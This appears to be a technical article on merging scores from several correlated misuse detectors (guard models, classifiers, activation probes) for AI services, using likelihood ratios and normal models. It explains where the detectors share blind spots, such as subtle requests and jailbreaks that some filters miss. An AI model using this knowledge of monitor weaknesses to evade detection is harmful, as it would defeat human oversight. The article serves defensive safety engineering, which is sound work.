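# Combining correlated misuse detectors: how dependence changes the combined ranking

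## Detectors, scores and what it means for two detectors to be dependent

A misuse detector scores a conversation with an AI model by how likely it is to be a harmful use of the model, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Companies that offer large language models train them to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks, which are prompts or series of prompts meant to get around this training, still work often enough that the companies run detectors as well. No single detector is reliable either, so a service often runs several on the same conversation and merges their scores into one ranking, from most to least suspicious. The quality of that ranking depends partly on how good each detector is and partly on whether the detectors make errors on the same inputs. Shared errors are easier to overlook than the quality of each detector, and much harder to measure.

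### What the detectors read

Most detectors read text. Some are classifiers, fairly small networks that read a prompt or a reply and output a probability of harm. Others are guard models, which are separate language models trained to classify prompts or responses against a safety policy. In a typical guard model, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the instructions contain the policy, the categories of harm and the dialogue, and the model outputs "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". A streaming version has an extra layer that labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as the protected model produces it.

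A bare label is a poor basis for a ranking, since thousands of inputs will share the label "unsafe" and nothing separates them. Guard models can usually yield something finer. Before a language model writes a token it computes a raw number, a logit, for every candidate token. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, an account of their own guardrail product, take the logits z of the words "safe" and "unsafe" at the first position of the answer and turn them into a score between 0 and 1:

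p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)]

*Granite Guardian* (2024) does much the same with "Yes" and "No", adding up the probabilities of all likely spellings of each. The guard model in *FlexGuard* (2026) writes a numeric risk score as part of its answer.

A detector's score is usually not the probability that the input is harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that Llama-Guard, a guard model from Meta, gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the whole prompt was a single space, and 18.2% when it was the single word "unsafe". Neither prompt contains a request. A score of 0.8 ranks an input above one that scored 0.7, but it does not follow that 80 in 100 inputs with that score are harmful.

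Specialised jailbreak detectors also read text, but they look for jailbreaking techniques rather than harmful topics. PromptGuard 2, which Meta describes in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), is a classifier of this kind, small enough to run on an ordinary processor. A harmful request in plain words uses no such technique, so it may well score low. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran a range of published attacks past several filters, using 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a benign prompt on the same topic. On the prompts that one of these attacks produced against the open model Mistral-7B, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 3%, LlamaGuard 43% and PromptGuard all of them. Across the whole study, nearly every attack technique was detectable by at least one filter. This is encouraging for combining detectors, although a rule that flags an input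 whenever any filter does also collects every filter's false alarms.

A probe reads no text. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads the internal activations of the protected model, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token on its way to the next word. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an account of Anthropic's jailbreak defences, give the basic form:

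p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W holds one learned weight for each activation, b is a learned constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A conversation has many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for combining its token scores into one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare several such rules in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The simplest is the mean.

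The main attraction of probes is that they need little extra computation, because the protected model computes its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model. *PGuard* (2026) calls detectors "native" if they draw their signal from the protected model and "external" if they are separate models that read the query and the response. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails, point out that native detectors require access to the model's internals, so customers who reach the model only through an interface can't use them.

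### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Detectors give scores as probabilities or logits, and either can be converted to the other. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and the sigmoid function converts it back. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are close together, but their logits are 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Inputs have the same order on both scales, so the choice of scale does not affect the ranking from a single detector. It can change the combined ranking when the scores of two detectors are added.

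To act on a score, a service sets a threshold, flags every input that scores at or above it, and lets the rest pass. The detector's recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either. The threshold a system runs at is its operating point. People usually state it as an FPR, because a raw threshold such as 0.62 is meaningful only to someone who knows the detector.

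Suppose a detector gives five harmful inputs the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30, and five benign inputs the scores 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.65, the detector flags three of the five harmful inputs and no benign ones, so recall is 60% and the false positive rate (FPR) is zero. At a threshold of 0.25, it flags all five harmful inputs and two benign ones, so recall is 100% and the FPR is 40%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR for every possible threshold.

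The area under that curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one, with ties counting as half. With five harmful and five benign inputs, one can compute it by checking all 25 harmful-benign pairs.

| Harmful input's score | Benign scores below it | Benign scores equal to it | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
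| 0.40 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | 21.5 of 25 |

The AUC is 21.5/25 = 0.86. A detector that scored inputs at random would get about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

The AUC averages over all false positive rates, including many that no service would tolerate, so detectors with similar AUCs can perform very differently at the rates services use. Suppose a second detector gives its highest score, 0.99, to a benign input and ranks all five harmful inputs above the other four benign ones. It ranks the harmful input higher in 20 of the 25 harmful-benign pairs, so its AUC is 0.80, not much lower than the first detector's. But if the service allows no false positives, the first detector catches 60% of the harmful inputs and the second catches none. On real traffic, services operate at false positive rates below about 0.1%, and that part of the curve contributes at most 0.001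 to the AUC.

### Why false positive rates have to be so low

Nearly all traffic is benign. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, and a service's detector has a recall of 80% at an FPR of 0.1%. In a million inputs, the detector flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones, so about 1 flag in 13 is correct. At an FPR of 1% with the same recall, only about 1 flag in 126 would be correct, and about 10,000 benign inputs would be refused or sent to a reviewer.

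For a share π of harmful inputs, the fraction of flags that are right (the precision) is

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR]

and π does much of the work. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive safety monitoring, reports precision at π = 8%, a figure it takes from earlier studies of user queries and treats as a rough proxy. At that rate the detector in the example would be right in almost 99 flags out of 100. The two figures for π differ because "malicious" can cover anything from rude requests to help with mass-casualty weapons, and the narrower and graver the category, the rarer it is.

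Developers set thresholds to limit false alarms on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare classifiers at thresholds where each refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. False alarms on benign security questions that resemble attacks get one twenty-fifth of the weight of those on ordinary traffic.

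A detector's false positive rate depends on the pool of benign inputs used to measure it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of its monitors to flag 1% of a WildChat sample. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### Agreement that is wanted and agreement that is not

In this example, detectors A and B each flag 90% of harmful inputs and 10% of benign ones, and both run on the same 100 harmful and 100 benign inputs. Flagging 10% of benign inputs would be far too much for a real service, but it keeps the numbers easy to read.

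| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Correlation of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful inputs | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 benign inputs | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0 |
| All 200 inputs | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0.64 |

Over all 200 inputs (the bottom row), the detectors agree 164 times and their flags have a correlation of 0.64. This correlation arises only because both detectors tend to flag harmful inputs and pass benign ones, as any two good detectors will. Among the harmful inputs alone, B's flags are independent of A's, since B catches 81 of the 90 that A caught and 9 of the 10 that A missed, which is 90% either way. The flags are also independent among the benign inputs. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the bottom row alone that B is largely a copy of A and switch it off to save money.

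The relevant correlation for combining two detectors is the class-conditional correlation, which is the correlation between their scores within the harmful inputs alone or within the benign inputs alone. Two detectors are conditionally independent if, once the class is known, knowing one score gives no information about the other. For yes-or-no flags, this is equivalent to a class-conditional correlation of zero, but for graded scores it is a stronger condition, because two scores can have zero correlation and still depend on each other nonlinearly.

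The overall figure is worse than uninformative, because it changes with the mix of the test set. The covariance of two detectors' outputs over all inputs is

average covariance within the classes + π(1 − π) × gap of A × gap of B

where a detector's gap is the difference between its average output on harmful and on benign inputs, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the table the within-class part is zero and the rest is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. Dividing by the variance of a flag, which is 0.25, gives the 0.64. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, the same two detectors show an overall correlation of about 0.0007.

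Another pair of detectors has the same individual rates, but its flags are correlated within each class. Five harmful inputs get past both detectors instead of one, and both wrongly flag the same five benign inputs instead of one. The class-conditional correlation is now 0.44. The overall correlation rises only from 0.64 to 0.80, but the number of joint misses (harmful inputs that every detector fails to flag) increases fivefold.

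Much weaker dependence can also hurt precision at realistic operating points. Suppose that, on the same million inputs, two detectors each have a recall of 80% at an FPR of 0.1%, and the service acts only when both flag. If the detectors are conditionally independent, both flag 64 of the harmful inputs and about one benign input. If they instead share a tenth of their false alarms, both flag about 100 benign inputs and most of the joint flags are wrong, even though the correlation among benign inputs is only about 0.1.

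Dependence within a class generally comes from some feature of the inputs that moves all the scores at once. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* offers a good candidate, since its seven main monitors all caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the protected model refused than of those it answered. This held at thresholds from 0.1% to 10% FPR wherever the ratio could be computed. A shared bias of this kind tends to produce correlation, though the result is not itself a measurement of it. Suppose half of all harmful inputs are blatant and half are subtle, and each of two detectors catches 95% of the blatant ones and 65% of the subtle ones. Each detector then has a recall of 80%, so if the two were independent across all harmful inputs, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. Even if they are independent within each half, they jointly miss 6.25%, and nearly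 all of those misses are subtle inputs. Measuring dependence therefore requires separating the classes before computing anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did for the harmful class when they correlated their detectors on jailbreak attempts alone.

Reviewers have time for only some cases, so a service has to decide from the detectors' scores which inputs to review first. Dependence between the detectors can affect that order. Suppose two detectors give one conversation scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and give another 0.6 and 0.6. If the detectors are conditionally independent given the class, the two scores of 0.6 are separate pieces of evidence. If the detectors are near-copies within each class, the second 0.6 mostly repeats the first. The average scores are 0.55 and 0.6 in both cases, so they don't reflect this difference.

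## Ranking by likelihood ratio

To put such conversations in order, a service has to turn all the scores on each one into a single number. The best number for this purpose is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a set of scores is for a harmful input than for a benign one. If s stands for all the scores on one input, p₁(s) for their probability among harmful inputs and p₀(s) for their probability among benign inputs, the ratio is

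L(s) = p₁(s) / p₀(s)

If two detectors both flag the same 60% of harmful inputs and the same 3% of benign ones, the combination "both flag" has a likelihood ratio of 20. With graded scores, p₁ and p₀ are probability densities for harmful and benign inputs, and the reasoning is otherwise the same. The ratio already includes any dependence between the detectors because it uses the joint probability of their scores.

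### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

The case for ranking by likelihood ratio rests on a result that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose the service can tolerate an FPR up to some limit. Among all rules that use only the scores and stay within that limit, none has higher recall than flagging every input whose likelihood ratio is above a threshold t, chosen to make the FPR equal that limit.

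The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any other rule whose false positive rate is no higher than its own. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) presents the proof in much the same form.

1. Set aside the score combinations that both rules flag. They add the same recall and the same FPR to each rule.
2. Every combination that only the ratio rule flags has a ratio above t, so its share of the harmful inputs is more than t times its share of the benign ones. Over all these combinations, the ratio rule gains recall of at least t times the FPR it spends on them.
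3. Every combination that only the rival flags has a ratio of t or less. There the rival gains recall of at most t times the FPR it spends.
4. The ratio rule uses the whole permitted FPR and the rival uses no more than that, so outside the overlap the ratio rule spends at least as much FPR as the rival. Its recall is therefore at least as high.

Flagging a combination of scores flags its share of the benign inputs and its share of the harmful ones. The likelihood ratio is the harmful share divided by the benign share, so flagging the combinations with the highest ratios first catches the largest share of harmful inputs at a given FPR. *Identifying Phase Space Boundaries with Voronoi Tessellations* (2016), a physics paper, makes the same argument graphically. Each combination adds a straight segment to the ROC curve, with a slope equal to its likelihood ratio, and the curve is highest when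 the steepest segments come first.

Detectors that only flag or pass produce few combinations of outputs, so the ratio rule may not hit the permitted FPR exactly. The usual fix is to flag a random fraction of the inputs whose combination is at the boundary. In a ranking, this amounts to ordering tied inputs randomly.

### One ranking for every threshold

Changing the target FPR changes the threshold t but not the order of the inputs. Ranking by joint likelihood ratio is therefore best at an FPR of 0.1% and at 10%, so a service can build the ranking before it chooses an operating point. No other ranking from the same scores has a higher ROC curve at any FPR, so none has a higher AUC.

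Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, apply the lemma to detectors that only flag or pass. With n detectors there are 2ⁿ patterns of flags, and a rule can flag or pass each pattern, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules. Five detectors give 32 patterns and over four billion rules. Sorting the 32 patterns by likelihood ratio and flagging from the top avoids a search through all those rules. They prove that no other rule on the same flags reaches a point above the resulting ROC curve.

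*Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) shows that the best ROC curve is concave. Its slope is the likelihood ratio, which falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom. A dent in a measured curve therefore suggests that the ranking has some inputs in the wrong order, although chance alone can produce a dent in a small test set. A concave curve doesn't prove that the ranking is the best possible, because a detector whose score discards useful information can still have one.

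A ranking depends only on order, so any increasing function of the likelihood ratio does equally well. The logarithm is one such function. Another is the true probability that an input is harmful, which for a harmful share π of the traffic is

P(harmful | s) = πL(s) / [πL(s) + 1 − π]

*Combining several screening tests* (McIntosh and Pepe, 2002) shows that, in cancer screening, ranking patients by the probability of disease given all their markers gives the highest ROC curve at every point.

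The formula also shows that π affects the probability but not the order. An input with a ratio of 192 has a 99.5% probability of being harmful in a test set that is half harmful, and about 1.9% in traffic where 1 input in 10,000 is harmful. In both cases it ranks above every input with a lower ratio. A ranking that is right on a balanced test set is therefore still right on real traffic, as long as each class has the same score distribution in both.

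### When the log ratios add up

The joint ratio of two detectors, A and B, always splits into two factors:

L(a, b) = L_A(a) × [p₁(b | a) / p₀(b | a)]

The first factor is A's likelihood ratio. In the second, p₁(b | a) is the probability that B gives the score b to a harmful input that A scored a, and p₀(b | a) is the same probability for a benign input. So the second factor measures what B's score adds to A's.

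If the detectors are conditionally independent, A's score has no bearing on B's within either class, and the second factor is simply B's own ratio. The same holds for each further detector. After taking logarithms, the joint ratio becomes a sum:

ln L(s) = ln L₁(s₁) + ln L₂(s₂) + … + ln Lₙ(sₙ)

A service can estimate each term in this independence rule without running two detectors on the same input, because each term depends on only one detector. For detectors that only flag or pass, the rule is a weighted vote. A flag from a detector with recall r and FPR f adds ln[r(1 − f) / (f(1 − r))] to the total. Engineers face the same problem when they combine decisions from radar stations and other sensors. Zhang, Theagarajan and colleagues (2018) note in *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* that a weighted sum of decisions is optimal for independent sensors, but that dependent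 sensors require the joint distribution, which is generally not available in advance.

The sum is wrong when detectors share information. If B is an exact copy of A, then A's score determines B's in both classes, so the second factor is 1 and B adds nothing. The independence rule still adds ln L_A twice, which squares the ratio. Real detectors are seldom exact copies, but partial dependence leads to partial double counting.

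Ranking by likelihood ratio partly settles the order of the two earlier conversations, one with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and the other with two scores of 0.6. If each score is the true probability of harm on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs, the likelihood ratio of a single score p is the odds, p / (1 − p). The odds are 9 and 0.25 for the first conversation and 1.5 and 1.5 for the second. If the detectors are conditionally independent, the odds multiply to 2.25 for each conversation, so the two tie. If the detectors are near-copies, the combined ratio for the second conversation is only about 1.5, and the single scores don't determine the ratio for the first. Near-copies hardly ever disagree as widely as 0.9 and 0.2, and finding that ratio would require counting how often they do so on harmful and on benign inputs.

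### Overconfidence without reordering

Double counting always distorts the likelihood ratios, but it doesn't always change the ranking. For example, two detectors might each have a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 5%, with 60% of harmful inputs and 3% of benign ones triggering both.

| Which detectors flag | Harmful inputs | Benign inputs | True ratio | Ratio by the independence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
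| Both | 60% | 3% | 20 | 225 |
| Only A | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| Only B | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| Neither | 10% | 93% | 0.11 | 0.07 |

A single flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.05 = 15, so the independence rule gives two flags a ratio of 15 × 15 = 225. But B flags 80% of the harmful inputs that A flags and 60% of the benign inputs that A flags, so B's flag multiplies the ratio by only 0.80/0.60 = 1.33, and the actual ratio for two flags is 20. When only one detector flags, the rule gives a ratio of 3.9, which is lower than the actual 7.5.

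The order of the rows is the same in both columns, so the two rankings are identical, with an AUC of about 0.92. But in traffic where 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, the independence rule implies that about 1 in 45 inputs with two flags is harmful, while the true figure is about 1 in 500. This error matters to anyone who uses the probability itself, for instance to decide how many reviewers to hire or whether to suspend an account automatically. It doesn't affect a service that reviews the top of the list and sets its threshold by measuring the FPR.

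Inputs with two flags still rank above inputs with one here because B confirms a larger share of A's correct flags (80%) than of its false alarms (60%). Enough shared false alarms would reverse the order. If both detectors flagged the same 4.5% of benign inputs and everything else stayed the same, B would confirm 90% of A's false alarms. The likelihood ratio would then be 13.3 for two flags and 30 for one, so an input flagged by only one detector would be more suspicious than one flagged by both.

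The order can also change when a third detector is added, even if A and B are exactly as in the table. With only those two, the independence rule is overconfident but still ranks inputs correctly. Let C be independent of both within each class, with a recall of 60% and an FPR of 0.5%. An input that only C flags has a true ratio of 12.9, and an input that A and B flag but C passes has a true ratio of 8.0. The independence rule gives 8.3 and 90 instead, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

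### When the order changes

The effect is clearest when one detector is an exact copy of another. For example, suppose detector A has a recall of 60% and an FPR of 5%, and A′ is a copy of A. Detector B has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 5%, and is independent of both within each class.

| Which detectors flag | Harmful inputs | Benign inputs | True ratio | Ratio by the independence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
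| A, A′ and B | 48% | 0.25% | 192 | 2,304 |
| Only B | 32% | 4.75% | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Only A and A′ | 12% | 4.75% | 2.5 | 30.3 |
| None | 8% | 90.25% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

In the weighted vote, a flag from A has a weight of 3.35 and a flag from B has a weight of 4.33, so B should outweigh A when they disagree. When a copy of A is also running, A's weight doubles to 6.70 and A outweighs B. Even without an exact copy, the order changes once the rule gives A about 1.3 times its proper weight.

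At an FPR of 5%, the correct ranking flags the first two rows of the table and has a recall of 48% + 32% = 80%. The independence rule flags the first and third rows instead, so its recall is only 48% + 12% = 60%. B alone would do better than the independence rule, with 80% recall at the same FPR.

The wrong order lowers the AUC only slightly, from 0.938 to 0.929, because it affects only pairs with one input in the second row and the other in the third. It misranks the pairs whose harmful input is in the second row (32% × 4.75% = 1.5% of all harmful-benign pairs) and correctly ranks those whose harmful input is in the third (12% × 4.75% = 0.6%). If all three detectors had an FPR of 0.1% with the same recalls, the AUC would fall by just 0.0002, but recall at an FPR of 0.1% would still drop from 80% to 60%.

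Uneven dependence causes the ranking errors in these examples. If all the detectors in a set are equally good and overlap to the same degree, the independence rule ranks cases by the number of flags. That order is correct as long as more flags mean a higher likelihood ratio. But if a service runs three text classifiers trained on similar data and one probe, the rule counts the classifiers' shared evidence almost three times, so they outweigh the probe in some cases where the probe should decide the ranking.

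Dependence can also require rules that no weighted vote with positive weights can express. In one constructed case from Barreno and colleagues, the first detector has a recall of 70% and an FPR of 20%, and the second has a recall of 42.5% and an FPR of 40%, so each does better than chance on its own. The likelihood ratio is 3.75 when only the first detector flags an input and 3.25 when both do. The second detector flags about 46% of the harmful inputs that the first one catches and 50% of its false alarms, so once the first has flagged an input, a flag from the second is slight evidence that the input is benign. In another of their cases, the ratio is 2 when neither detector flags an input and 0.4 or less when exactly one does. No weighted sum of the flags can reproduce the ranking in that case, even with negative weights. These distributions are artificial, and real misuse detectors may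 never behave like the second case, but the cases show that a vote with well-chosen weights is not guaranteed to be good enough.

### Why wrong probabilities often rank well

Machine learning researchers call the independence rule naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the attributes of an example as independent within each class. It is known for working well even on data that plainly violate this assumption. Domingos and Pazzani (1997) explain why in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*. A classifier that only has to choose the likelier class can make large errors in its probabilities and still choose correctly. For example, if the true probability of a class is 0.51 and naive Bayes estimates 0.99, it still chooses the likelier class.

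Domingos and Pazzani also analyse a copied attribute. Let p be the probability of the positive class given attribute A alone, and let q be the probability given an independent attribute C alone, with the two classes equally common. The correct rule chooses the positive class when q > 1 − p. With an exact copy of A in the data, naive Bayes chooses it when

q > (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

The rules give different classifications only in two narrow regions, which together cover about a tenth of the square of possible values of p and q. For example, at p = 0.7 and q = 0.2, the true odds are 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58, which favours the negative class, but counting A twice gives 1.36, which favours the positive class. This can happen only when A and C favour opposite classes. When they favour the same class, counting A twice makes the odds too extreme but doesn't change the classification.

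Their experiments support the argument. Naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5, a widely used decision tree program, on 19 of 28 public data sets and less accurate on the other 9. Many of these data sets had strong dependence between attributes, but the average dependence between pairs of attributes accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the accuracy gap between the two programs.

These results concern a yes-or-no decision at a single threshold. A ranking can be wrong even when all those decisions are right. The input with an estimate of 0.99 and a true probability of 0.51 is on the correct side of 0.5, but it would rank above an input whose probability is correctly estimated at 0.9. However, an error that shifts all the estimates without changing their order doesn't affect the ranking, even if it changes some decisions. *Naive Bayesian Classifiers for Ranking* (Zhang and Su, 2004)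 gives an example in which each item has 25 yes-or-no attributes and is positive if at least 8 of them are true. Naive Bayes wrongly classifies items with 6 or 7 true attributes as positive, yet it ranks every positive item above every negative one. The attributes are interchangeable, much like equally good detectors with equal overlap.

Zhang and Su also compared rankings on 15 public data sets. Naive Bayes had an average AUC of 0.904, against 0.853 for C4.4, a version of the C4.5 decision tree adapted for ranking. This is decent evidence that the independence rule is a reasonable default, but it shows little about how much the rule loses at a strict operating point, because they compared naive Bayes with a decision tree rather than the true likelihood ratio, and they measured AUC. In the example of the copied detector, AUC barely moved while recall at the operating point fell by a quarter.

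### What the lemma takes for granted

The lemma requires two completely specified distributions, as *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024) states. Nobody has these distributions for misuse detection. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025), which uses the lemma to decide when a classifier should decline to answer, acknowledges the same difficulty and approximates the ratio. A service must also approximate it, usually by fitting a model to labelled examples, and the guarantee then holds only to the extent that the approximation preserves the order given by the true ratio.

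More data would not remove every difficulty, because the harmful class has no fixed distribution. It is a mixture of different kinds of attack, and its likelihood ratio is a weighted average of the ratios for each kind:

L(s) = w₁L₁(s) + w₂L₂(s) + …

where each weight w is that kind's share of all harmful inputs. People who attack a service change their methods when the old ones stop working, and the weights change with them. The benign distribution can move too, for example when a service acquires a new group of customers.

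A change in the weights can reverse the order of two combinations. Suppose A is a classifier for harmful topics that catches 80% of plain harmful requests and 20% of jailbreaks, while B is a jailbreak detector that catches 20% of plain harmful requests and 80% of jailbreaks. Each has an FPR of 5%, and they are independent among plain requests, among jailbreaks and among benign inputs. If three quarters of the harmful inputs are plain requests, the likelihood ratio is 10.3 when only A flags and 4.0 when only B flags. If three quarters are jailbreaks, the two ratios swap. After such a change, a service that keeps its old ranking has a recall of 35% at an FPR of 5%, compared with 65% for the correct ranking, even though both detectors still catch the same share of each kind of attack.

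*Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (2021) describes the general problem. The lemma does not extend to hypotheses with unknown parameters because the best test usually depends on their values, although in some special cases one test is best for all values. Here the unknown parameter is the mixture of attacks. Under any mixture, inputs flagged by both detectors rank first and inputs flagged by neither rank last. The mixture can change only the order of inputs flagged by the first detector alone relative to those flagged by the second alone.

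One response is to choose the weights instead of taking them from last month's attacks. By the lemma, the resulting ranking has the best average recall under the chosen weights, but it may not have the best recall for the mixture that arrives. With equal weights on plain requests and jailbreaks, the two kinds of single flag tie, and ordering them randomly gives 50% recall at a 5% FPR under either mixture. That is 15 points lower than the best ranking for each mixture, and 15 points higher than the old ranking after the change.

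## How much a second detector adds at a given correlation

The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the best ranking, but how much that ranking improves on one detector's depends on the distribution of the scores. Medical statisticians have studied the same question for decades, because doctors also combine imperfect tests, often blood markers, to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Many of their results come from one simple model.

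### The normal model

In the model, each detector's scores follow a bell curve with variance 1. The mean is 0 for benign inputs and d for harmful ones, so d is the distance between the classes in standard deviations. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one is then normal with mean d and variance 2, which gives

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Recall at a given FPR is Φ(d − z), where z is the threshold with that share of benign inputs above it: 1.64 for an FPR of 5% and 3.09 for 0.1%. A detector with an AUC of 0.90 has d = 1.81, and its recall at an FPR of 0.1% is only 10%.

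Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution, and probabilities between 0 and 1 can't. But as Bansal and Pepe (2011) point out in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, transforming a score without changing the order of its values leaves its ROC curve unchanged, so each detector's scores only need to be normal after some such transformation. The model also assumes that the transformed scores are jointly normal, which is harder to justify. At an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold is more than three standard deviations above the benign mean, and few test sets contain enough benign inputs that far out to check the shape of the distribution. The recall figures below therefore show how much dependence can matter, but don't predict recall for any particular service.

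Now add a second detector, B, to a first detector, A. Let ρ be their class-conditional correlation, for the moment the same in both classes. Part of B's score is predictable from A's, and what remains is the residual b − ρa. Within each class this residual is independent of A. Its variance is 1 − ρ², and its mean is higher for harmful inputs than for benign ones by d_B − ρd_A. For independent normal scores the log likelihood ratios add, and so do the squared separations (each in units of its own standard deviation). This gives the separation D of the best combined score:

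D² = d_A² + (d_B − ρd_A)² / (1 − ρ²)

The first term is what A achieves alone and the second is what B adds. The combined score is also normal, so its AUC is Φ(D/√2) and its recall is Φ(D − z). Collecting the terms in a and b gives the weights:

weight of A ∝ d_A − ρd_B

weight of B ∝ d_B − ρd_A

For any number of detectors, the same result in matrix form is w = Σ⁻¹d and D² = dᵀΣ⁻¹d, where d lists the detectors' separations, Σ is their correlation matrix, and D is called the Mahalanobis distance. *Novel metrics for evaluating improvement in discrimination* (Pencina and Demler, 2011) shows that under these assumptions the gain in AUC and two alternative measures of improvement are all functions of D².

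No other rule, linear or not, does better in this model. The log likelihood ratio usually contains squares and products of the scores, but these cancel when both classes have the same Σ, leaving only the weighted sum. Su and Liu published the best linear combination for medical markers in 1993, and *Linear combination methods to improve diagnostic/prognostic accuracy on future observations* (Kang, Liu and Tian, 2013) reviews the field.

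### Two equally good detectors

If both detectors have the same d, the weights are equal, so a plain average is the best combination, and the formula reduces to

D² = 2d² / (1 + ρ)

For two detectors that each have an AUC of 0.90, it gives these results.

| Correlation within each class | Combined AUC | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.979 | 41% |
| 0 | 0.965 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.951 | 23% |
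| 0.5 | 0.931 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.918 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.906 | 11% |
| One detector alone | 0.900 | 10% |

An independent second detector triples recall at the strict operating point. At a correlation of 0.5 most of that gain disappears, and at 0.9 the second detector adds about one percentage point of recall. Even a correlation of 0.2 removes more than a third of the gain in recall. It removes only about a fifth of the gain in AUC, so a team that looks only at AUC will underestimate the loss in recall.

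Trick and Rothkopf (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, using a different model in which the classifiers output probabilities. The more correlated two classifiers are, the less combining them should reduce uncertainty, and at a correlation of 1, combining them should not reduce it at all.

In the table, a negative correlation is better than zero because averaging cancels some of the errors when one detector's run high where the other's run low. In *Impact of correlation on predictive ability of biomarkers*, Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013) prove for normal data that zero correlation is often detrimental, and that negative correlation helps when both predictors point in the same direction. They advise researchers to look for new predictors that correlate negatively with the existing risk score. *Microsimulation model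 to predict incremental value of biomarkers added to prognostic models* reports simulations based on about 8,500 people in a heart disease data set. A new marker raised the AUC by 0.003 to 0.051 when it was uncorrelated with the standard risk factors, by 0.002 to 0.024 when the correlation was positive, and by 0.026 to 0.101 when it was negative.

Two detectors can be negatively correlated within the harmful class, even if both look for misuse, when they specialise in different kinds of attack. In the earlier example, the topic classifier and the jailbreak detector each caught 80% of the kind it specialised in and 20% of the other. If the two kinds are equally common, the detectors' flags have a correlation of −0.36 among harmful inputs.

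A service considering a second detector usually knows how good each detector is alone. With that held fixed, positive correlation between two equal detectors always makes the combined ranking worse. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* appears to contradict this by reporting that the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.68 as the correlation between two predictors increased from −0.2 to 0.4. But the study held the adjusted odds ratios fixed instead, which in effect fixes the weights in the combined score. With fixed positive weights, each predictor must become better on its own as the correlation rises, because it also carries part of the other's signal.

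### Adding more detectors

For k equally good detectors with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the separation is

D² = d² × k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The combined score of k detectors with pairwise correlation ρ has a squared separation of kd² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where d is the separation of each detector alone. If the detectors were independent, it would be kd². The effective number of detectors, meaning the number of independent detectors that would carry the same information, is therefore k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.5, three detectors are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, five to 1.67 and ten to 1.82. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. However many detectors with an AUC of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.5 are combined, they carry no more information than two independent ones, and their recall at an FPR of 0.1% stays below 30%.

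A service would need five independent detectors, each with an AUC of 0.90, to catch 80% of harmful inputs at an FPR of 0.1%. It would need 65 if the correlation between detectors were 0.2, and no number would be enough if it were 0.25.

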